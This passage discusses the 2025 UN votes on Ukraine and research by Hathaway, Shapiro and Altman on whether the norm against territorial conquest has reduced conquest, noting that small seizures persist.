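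Later votes showed how much depends on a leading state. In February 2025 the UN General Assembly again supported Ukraine, but by only 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions, and the United States voted against. The same day the Security Council adopted an American resolution that called for peace without blaming Russia.

The rule against conquest may still have had some effect. Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro estimate in *The Internationalists* (2017) that an average state's annual chance of losing territory to conquest fell from 1.33% before states outlawed war in 1928 to 0.17% after 1948. Nuclear weapons and American alliances could explain much of that fall. Dan Altman's *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945 and the Limits of the Territorial Integrity Norm* (2020) finds that attempts to conquer whole states have become rare, while seizures of small areas have continued. An aggressor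 that takes one island or border district gives distant states very little reason to contribute to resistance, and it may then be able to take another.
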